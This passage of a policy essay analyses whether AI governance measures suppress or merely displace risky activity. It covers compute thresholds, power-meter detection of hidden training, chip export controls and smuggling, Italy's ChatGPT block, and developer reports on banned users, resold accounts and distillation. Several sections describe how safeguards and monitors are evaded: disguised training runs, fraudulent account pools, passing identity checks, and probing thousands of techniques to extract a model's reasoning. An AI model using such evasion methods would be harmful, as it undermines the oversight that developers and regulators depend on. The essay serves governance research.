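This result is theoretical, and Seferis and Fist did not test the method on real jobs. Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. Companies that own their data centers would report on themselves. Providers might not know who controls a corporate customer, just as tax authorities might not. And some countries might not take part.

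*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises another objection, that the defense fails if a provider can't recognize training on its own chips. Seferis and Fist partly avoid this by flagging every sufficiently large job, whether or not it looks like training, but inspectors then have to work out which of those jobs are training. They assume that false alarms will be easy to handle because so few companies work at this scale. That may be too optimistic now that companies use so much computing power to run finished models, since many large jobs will be ordinary services that inspectors have to clear. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

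Power meters might help detect training runs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the electricity use of data centers and looked for the regular pattern that training produces. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training experiments, that disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

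The providers in Seferis and Fist's scheme would have to share a customer identifier, which could be a pseudonym, and the size, timing and data traffic of each large job. They would not need to read the customer's code or training data. They already collect most of what they would share, so the main obstacle is political. No general rule requires them to pool this information, and Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets authorities demand cloud records or require customer checks.

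### How much time an extra cost buys

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) adds change over time to the rational-choice account of switching. In this RAND model, the cost of acquiring an AI capability falls after the first developer demonstrates it, so more and more actors find it worth having.

Suppose 100 actors value a capability at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 million, and it costs $80 million to acquire. Only 20 of them find it worthwhile. If the cost halves every eight months, 60 find it worthwhile after eight months and 80 after 16. Suppose monitoring then doubles the cost for anyone who wants to stay hidden. At first the cost is $160 million and nobody pays it. After eight months it is $80 million and 20 actors pay it. Doubling the cost delays each stage by one halving period, which here is eight months.

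By the same reasoning, the power meters would delay a developer by about eight to 15 months if they increase the compute it needs by 93% to 267%. This assumes that compute is the main cost and that its price per unit of capability keeps halving every eight months. The figures come from small-scale training and from a historical trend that may have changed, so the real delay could be quite different. Monitoring of this kind might suppress dangerous training by the least motivated actors for a year or so, but it would keep doing so only if evasion became more expensive every year.

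### A first filter

Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models regulators should examine first. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall mainly on organizations that can afford them. No other measure they considered does as well on all these points. They recommend reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year and raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

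Critics object that compute is a poor guide to danger. Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the matter, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* that models above a threshold may be no riskier than those below it, and that developers may focus on gaming the threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules built around ever-larger pre-training runs would work less well if progress came from other sources. California's legislators accepted part of this criticism when they passed SB 53. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

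Erben and colleagues report that training compute predicts how well a model predicts text, but is weakly related to its average performance across many tasks and doesn't reliably predict its performance on any particular task. This supports critics of compute thresholds, because a regulator worried about biological weapons or hacking cares about particular tasks. Compute can help the regulator choose which models to test, but a model below the threshold may still be dangerous.

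Much of the disagreement comes from two different goals, and the EU's single threshold can't serve both. If regulators want to find out what the most advanced models can do, drift is a minor problem, because new capabilities have usually appeared first in large training runs. As more models exceed a fixed threshold, regulators then have a reason to raise it. If they want to control every model with a given dangerous capability, they have to keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which brings in more developers, including smaller ones.

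Displacement is also likely to be a smaller problem for the first goal than for the second, because a company competing to build the strongest model can't easily shrink its training run. Companies that need only a good model can stay below the compute threshold more easily, but many of them would have trained smaller models anyway, so staying below it isn't evidence that the rule made them train smaller models.

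The value of a compute threshold as a regulator's first filter depends on how soon others can match the models it covers. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A regulator who learned of a new hacking capability from a covered model would have about that long to prepare before people could run a model with a similar capability on unmonitored machines.

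## Trade and enforcement records on chips and rented computing power

There is little public evidence of developers trying to avoid compute thresholds. There is much more for US export controls on AI chips, in company accounts, indictments, purchase contracts and reported rental deals. The controls began in October 2022 and covered chips shipped to China. For the next four years, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US government extended the controls to large rentals.

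Analysts compare these routes by converting chips into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. The measure leaves out memory, reliability and software, so it is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is.

### From one permitted chip to the next

The first controls restricted chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly, so Nvidia could legally sell them in China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies bought A100s equivalent to about 62,000 H100s in the two years before the controls, and A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 in the year after. Purchases rose despite the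 controls, though they might have grown even faster without them, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere.

The government restricted those chips too in October 2023. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had about 15% of the calculating speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time, but its high memory bandwidth made it good at running trained models. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to about 224,000 H100s, before the US began requiring a license for them in April 2025.

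The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China between April and July. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal sales had averaged about 45,000 a quarter, if Nvidia sold the H20s over five quarters. The similarity between these figures doesn't establish complete displacement, because smuggling had begun well before April and nobody has a comparable figure for the previous quarter. Many of the smuggled chips were also far more powerful than the H20, and Chinese buyers would probably have wanted them anyway.

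The US lifted its restriction on H20 chip sales to China in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then blocked purchases to encourage the use of domestic chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of the faster H200 to China case by case. Among other conditions, buyers had to run know-your-customer checks meant to prevent unauthorized remote use. Licenses reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 chips (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Chinese buyers still could not purchase Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but they could rent them abroad in any quantity without such checks.

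### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI lists 12 cases of alleged smuggling or missing chips from indictments and press investigations. The cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and two account for nearly 90% of that. In one, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

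Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators have surely missed some cases. Epoch AI assumed that they detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gave about 700,000. Combining them produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

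ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, but it is sensitive to single events. News of the Supermicro case alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled. If customs officers had stopped the same share of chips each year, the amount of smuggled compute would still have grown with each new generation of chips.

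The trade inside China is fairly open, since selling these chips there is legal. In a non-exhaustive search, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and concluded that restricted chips were still arriving. Listings and contracts are good evidence that the route exists but weak evidence of volume, since a listing may be a fraud or a duplicate.

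### Rented chips

Rented computing power is harder to count, although renting was legal and some deals were public. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity planned for Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

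ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). King puts the likely figure at around 670,000, based on deals that journalists have confirmed. King's upper bound of 9 million includes all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide, minus what the leading US labs use. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

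*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had proposed a way to get this information. US providers would check any customer who wanted as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models. Only a handful of customers would have needed that much. The provider would establish who owned and controlled the customer, ask what the compute was for, watch for usage that didn't fit the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government.

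Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A provider knows how much compute its customer uses and can cut off access at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They expected a ban to push Chinese developers toward domestic chips or toward access elsewhere, where the US would know less about what they were doing.

They also drew a lesson from US banking law, which required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Regulators did not enforce this between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive, for example by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. A lack of evasion under a new rule can therefore mean that nobody expects enforcement.

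In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could assist malicious hacking, according to the law firm Blank Rome. The department did not adopt the rule. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described it as a proposal, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk was still urging the department to implement it.

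Two broader plans to control chip exports also failed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

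### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centers in other countries.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data center that starts supplying such companies after receiving its chips also needs a license. BIS will decide applications case by case.

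The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by a US think tank that favors strict controls, implies a TPP of about 60,000 for Nvidia's B300, so the rule's threshold equals only about 200 of these chips. Tencent's deal in Japan was around 50 times that threshold. A company that kept to 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a single model, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

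The threshold applies to a single data center or several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "linked" means that the sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A customer with small contracts at several unrelated providers might stay below the threshold at each, like the bank customers who split their deposits. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but Egan and Heim warned that US competition law might limit such sharing.

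Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to the next generation of chips. That threat is serious for a company that rents out the latest hardware, but weaker for one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

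The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers them less of a security threat. But an exemption based on purpose is hard to enforce because, as Egan and Heim had noted, providers struggle to verify what customers say about their plans.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not a Chinese company will use them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS chose these countries because chips might be diverted from them, and it threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule could reduce smuggling, although the same kind of business could move to a sixth country.

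### How much the controls displaced

The estimates below cover purchases and access up to the end of 2025 or early 2026.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
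| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 | Up to 9 million | King |

ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A companion ChinaTalk article reached the same figure by working from the computing that Chinese models needed. This agreement is only limited support for the total, because it depends on the article's assumption that companies use only 20% of their total capacity. That assumption multiplied the article's minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents by five. Assuming 30% would have given a total under 1.9 million.

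Measuring displacement also requires an estimate of what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. IFP's figures allow a rough one, on these assumptions:

- Nvidia had supplied the equivalent of about 12.7 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025.
- Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought 26% of them, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. That is 3.3 million.
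- They legally bought 460,000 foreign chips, as ChinaTalk estimates, so the controls kept about 2.8 million from them.
- All smuggling is displacement, because companies would have had no reason to smuggle chips they could buy legally.
- Half of the rented compute and half of the Chinese chips are displacement. The other half would have existed anyway.

No data support the last assumption. Some foreign rental would have happened without controls, since Chinese companies serve customers abroad, and the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry in any case. Epoch AI's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's medians for the rest give a replacement of 660,000 + 515,000 + 450,000, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is 57% of the 2.8 million.

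The table shows how far the answer depends on the two weakest assumptions.

| What counts as displacement | China would have bought 15% | 26% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling only | 46% | 23% | 13% |
| Smuggling and half of the rest | 113% | 57% | 31% |
| Smuggling and all of the rest | 180% | 92% | 49% |

The 15% column allows for the possibility that China's share would have shrunk as American companies bought enormous numbers of chips after 2022. The 45% column uses an IFP scenario in which Chinese companies stockpile chips, though they would have had less reason to do so if nobody expected controls. Results above 100% mean the replacement compute was larger than the loss, so some of it must have been growth that would have happened without the controls.

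With China's share at 26%, displacement plausibly ranges from about 25% to 90%. Uncertainty about smuggling affects the estimate almost as much as the choice of what to count. Replacing Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate with either end of its range changes the central figure from 57% to 44% or 91%.

On the central assumptions, Chinese companies would have had about 4.3 million H100-equivalents without the controls but had about 3.1 million, a reduction of 28%. The controls therefore probably suppressed a good deal of Chinese computing, though much less than was lost in legal purchases. The displaced share is also lower than the four-fifths in the tax treaties and the American age checks, as expected when substitutes are scarce and expensive, but the range is so wide that this comparison is weak evidence.

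All of this concerns computing power in Chinese hands. If Nvidia could not have made more chips, buyers in other countries got the chips that Chinese companies didn't, and the world's total was the same. That would suit a government worried about China in particular, but it wouldn't help one worried about large training runs wherever they take place.

### What the replacements cost

Counting in H100-equivalents probably overstates how well the other routes replaced legal purchases. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's technical support. IFP describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and says developers train Chinese models overwhelmingly on American hardware.

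Rented chips are a closer substitute. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data center. That seems wrong, since the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle than the delay.

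Smuggled servers sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. A company with a fixed budget would therefore get half to two-thirds as many chips, even if smugglers could supply all it wanted. In one of Epoch AI's cases, though, a broker resold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a 28% markup.

Some evidence also points against high costs. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs* cites an earlier Financial Times finding that small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with $10 in the US. But Chinese companies had bought many A100s legally before the controls, and the A100 was already an old chip. Low rental prices for A100s therefore don't rule out a severe shortage of the hardware needed for the most advanced models.

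Reports from Chinese developers suggest such a shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes visits to several leading Chinese labs in 2026 and concludes that a lack of compute is holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Chinese executives have some reason to complain in public, since doing so may bring them subsidies or looser controls, but estimates of chip ownership also suggest a shortage. King projects that the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5% of what the US owns.

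Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, illustrates how one company may use several routes to Nvidia chips at once. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that in early November it was seeking capacity from European neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

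Days later, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers would hold 256 chips, or about 15 million TPP. The same contract in another country would have been just over the new threshold.

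Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week BIS announced the rule, The Information reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The cancellation is fairly good evidence that the rule closed that route.

### Slower developers and new suppliers

Supporters of the controls see these costs and shortages as evidence that the controls are working. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to compute. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Supporters see smuggling and renting as reasons to extend the controls, because companies would not pay for such awkward routes if they had good alternatives at home.

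Critics argue that the controls are creating those alternatives. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, reports that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened, and that developers increasingly adapt their models to these chips. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the controls and a lack of capital had led Chinese labs to focus on efficiency, while the government pursued self-sufficiency in nearly every part of the chip supply chain. If this continues, Chinese developers could eventually move to chips that US rules don't cover.

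IFP forecasts that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, only 1 to 2% of US production. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia this decade, because it can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes. Separate US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason. Restricting chips while letting Chinese factories buy that equipment might have built up Chinese rivals much faster.

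According to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei stockpiled before the US tightened the rules. Some of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the domestic row therefore come from foreign production that reached China by another route, and the stockpile will run out.

It is hard to tell how much of the domestic growth the controls caused. China's five-year plans had made technological self-reliance a national priority before October 2022. China also banned H20 purchases when the US was willing to allow them, which suggests that the government would have favored local chips even without the controls.

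The controls may also have affected activity other than the chip trade. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often programmers copied public software projects related to language models in order to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project associated with China and by 0.012 per American project. The difference was greatest around chip controls. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward ways to train and run models with less compute.

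The Chinese increase amounts to about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues present it as an association, and it may partly reflect the general boom in Chinese AI. China also promoted open-source software before the controls began. But if restrictions on compute encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, the restrictions increase the supply of models that anyone can run without monitoring. Controls on one country's computing power would then weaken the monitoring of model access everywhere else.

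### A comparison in February 2027

To see what happens when a rule extends to a route it had left open, researchers could compare Chinese companies' overseas rentals, black-market prices and model releases before and after the 90-day period ends on February 17, 2027.

Prices may be the most useful of these, because they should change differently depending on how companies respond. If companies that lose rentals turn to smugglers, the markup on smuggled Blackwell chips should rise above the 1.5 to 2 times that Epoch AI reports. If they do less computing instead, the markup should stay about the same. The new licenses for the five countries could also raise prices by reducing smugglers' supply, so researchers would need to know whether volumes rose as well.

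The months just before February are a poor baseline. Moonshot canceled its Indonesian deal in November, and sellers of Nvidia hardware reportedly began to turn away cloud companies with Chinese customers. A comparison that starts in December or January would miss these early effects and understate the rule's impact. Rentals from before November would be a better baseline, if providers disclose them.

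Other customers of the same data centers would make a misleading comparison group, since they may take over the capacity that Chinese companies give up. Exempt recommender systems would also make a misleading comparison. If Chinese companies' reported use of foreign chips for recommendations grew suddenly after February, this could be ordinary growth or other work reported as recommendations.

If BIS grants most license applications, Chinese companies may keep nearly all their rented compute, but the US government will know for the first time where much of it is and who is using it. A fall in rentals without a rise in smuggling would be evidence of suppression. If rentals hold steady under license, the rule will have allowed the government to monitor them without reducing them.

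## Observations of model access after bans, blocks and identity checks

Evidence on model access is more limited than evidence on chips. Chip shipments and contracts leave records, so researchers could estimate where Chinese developers turned when US rules cut off a supply. A person who loses access to an AI model can find another in minutes, and the only record may belong to the company that runs the new one. Economists have studied one national block with outside data, but for most other cases the main evidence comes from the developers that imposed the bans.

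### Italy without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The block covered only ChatGPT, so GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology, remained available. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, and guides to doing so circulated online.

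*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares about 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before Italy's ChatGPT block and four after it. On an average day, 23% of users recorded some output, and the block did not significantly change that share among Italians overall. Among Italians who had joined GitHub since 2017, the share rose by about two percentage points, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down. The clearest loss was in closing "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project, which Italians became about a third less likely to do on a given day.

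The estimated effect of the block depends heavily on the measure. The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organization fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. Only about 2% of users made a release on a given day, and broader measures of activity in the same data showed no significant change. A 2024 version with more than four times as many users replaced the first. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the block, estimated that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

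The evidence that people looked for workarounds is more consistent. On the first working day after the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale than data from other EU countries predicted, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Italian use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. Searches fell back within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that this was because people had found a way in, but searches would also have fallen if people had given up on ChatGPT.

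None of these figures measures how much Italians' use of ChatGPT fell. The searches came from all internet users, and GitHub records the code people wrote but not whether they used ChatGPT to write it. Workarounds also reduce any effect on output. If losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 10%, but 40% of programmers get around the block, average output falls by only 6%. A small effect could therefore mean that ChatGPT mattered little to programmers or that the block stopped few of them from using it.

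### What banned and refused users did next

Italy's block on ChatGPT applied to all users there, most of whom were doing nothing risky. Developers' threat reports cover people a company caught misusing its models, and sometimes describe what those people did afterward.

Some banned users came back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, people working for the Chinese company Alibaba reached Anthropic's Claude models through two large pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the other. Switching took almost no effort because the second pool already existed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to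 write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to train its own model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and to another US company's leading model, expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker. This is the clearest case of displacement in these reports because Anthropic knew why the employees switched. Stronger monitoring of Fable moved some of the activity to another Anthropic model that was less guarded.

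A project can also continue after a model refuses to help with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which apparently had gone ahead with five of its six planned themes.

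The user's other requests described a much larger program that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. OpenAI did not establish that either model replaced ChatGPT in planning the campaign, and the program employed hundreds of people who could have written the plan themselves. The campaign achieved little. The posts that OpenAI found had almost no engagement, and the user reported that social media platforms had removed nearly 200 of its accounts within days. The platforms' monitoring may have done more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal.

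Sometimes a user who is refused settles for a different request. A Russian-speaking operator producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but without the accusation that Anthropic considered the most aggressive part. In criminological terms, this was benign displacement, at least compared with the original request.

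One case looks more like suppression. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. But the group already had working access to ordinary models, so it missed only the improvement it had hoped to get from the unreleased one.

Many of these groups were using several companies' models before anyone banned them. A fraudulent dating business used Claude for conversations, a smaller model from another company for short replies, and a third model for pictures. Unfamiliarity with the alternatives would not stop such a group from switching. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found, which could make switching harder if they banned the group too.

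### Who disappears from the records

These cases may overstate how often banned users carry on, because a company may notice again those who do but will see no trace of those who stop. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be.

| What 1,000 banned users did | Number | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 500 | Nothing |
| Moved to another company's model | 250 | Nothing, unless that company shares its records |
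| Ran an open-weight model privately | 100 | Nothing |
| Opened a new account with the same company | 150 | It recognizes 50 of them |

Half of these users carried on. The company can trace only 50 people, all of whom carried on, so its case studies would make displacement look universal. If it instead assumed that everyone else had stopped, it would estimate displacement at 5%.

The choice of cases adds to the bias. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. State agencies and organized criminals are more likely to qualify than a teenager who asks for something forbidden and gives up after losing the account. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It selected them from a larger group of such accounts because they contained enough detail for a thorough assessment.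 Users who did a lot before Anthropic caught them would leave more detail, and they may also have been the most determined.

The companies also have a stake in what they report. A developer looks good when it reports that its safeguards drove someone away, and the Chinese companies in Anthropic's report are its competitors. The cases still deserve consideration because several include specific account numbers and dates, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions against its logs.

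Developers could reduce the uncertainty by checking whether users banned by one company reappear at another. If five companies found that 20% did so within three months, that figure would be a minimum estimate of displacement, because it would miss anyone who used a false identity or a private machine. Companies already exchange information about particular threats, but the reports don't include a count of banned users who reappear elsewhere.

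### Identity checks and resold accounts

An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale of access or use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, including China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail. It does not publish how many users pass, fail or leave when asked, so the effect on total misuse is unknown. Some of those who leave may be legitimate customers who object to showing an identity document, just as age checks drove some adults to websites without them.

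The regional restrictions have produced a market in accounts. Resellers open thousands of accounts with false details or stolen payment cards and pass on requests from customers whom Anthropic would refuse. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

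Once a reseller has built a network for one large customer, it can serve others at little extra cost. This resembles the feedback in the switching model, where each person who moves makes it easier for the next. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against the whole group. That should make returning harder than banning accounts one at a time would, though the Alibaba case shows that a ban can miss an entire second pool of accounts.

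Stolen access is harder to address with identity checks. For about a month, a French-speaking activist attacked European political organizations, getting all model access through keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. An identity check would have confirmed a real customer who had no part in the attacks. Criminals can also get past the checks themselves. Another criminal group in the report had automated the process of passing identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later.

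People who seek unmonitored access can be defrauded. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Buyers of unauthorized access can't easily complain to Anthropic, and some may decide that the discount isn't worth the risk. Such fraud discourages switching, as rival dealers did in Jersey City.

### Training on a rival's answers

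Most misuse of a model ends when the user loses access. Distillation can outlast a ban, because a developer that has trained on a stronger model's answers keeps both the answers and the resulting model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed unauthorized distillation of Claude to seven Chinese companies. It gives totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Rough daily average |
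|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are accurate only if the first two campaigns ran for the full three months. The figures can't show whether distillation is rising or falling, because Anthropic measured each company over a different period while improving its detection. They also cover only the traffic that Anthropic recognized.

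Anthropic has made Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more valuable to a rival than the summary. Other software detects patterns typical of distillation and blocks the requests. But a large customer can test many ways around these defenses. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If 1% of 12,000 techniques succeed, the attacker has 120 that work, even though the defense stopped 99% of the attempts. The share of requests that a monitor blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much a persistent user eventually obtains.

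A developer may not need an account to get training data from Claude, because resellers can save their customers' conversations with it and sell them. The Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it bought from outside vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company and offered access only to American models, apparently to collect the conversations. In such cases the people using Claude may be programmers doing ordinary work, with nothing in their requests for a monitor to flag.

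Failing to stop distillation on a monitored service can also make it easier for all of that service's other misusers to switch to another model. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers, so if that model's developer publishes the weights, anyone banned from Claude gains a better alternative.

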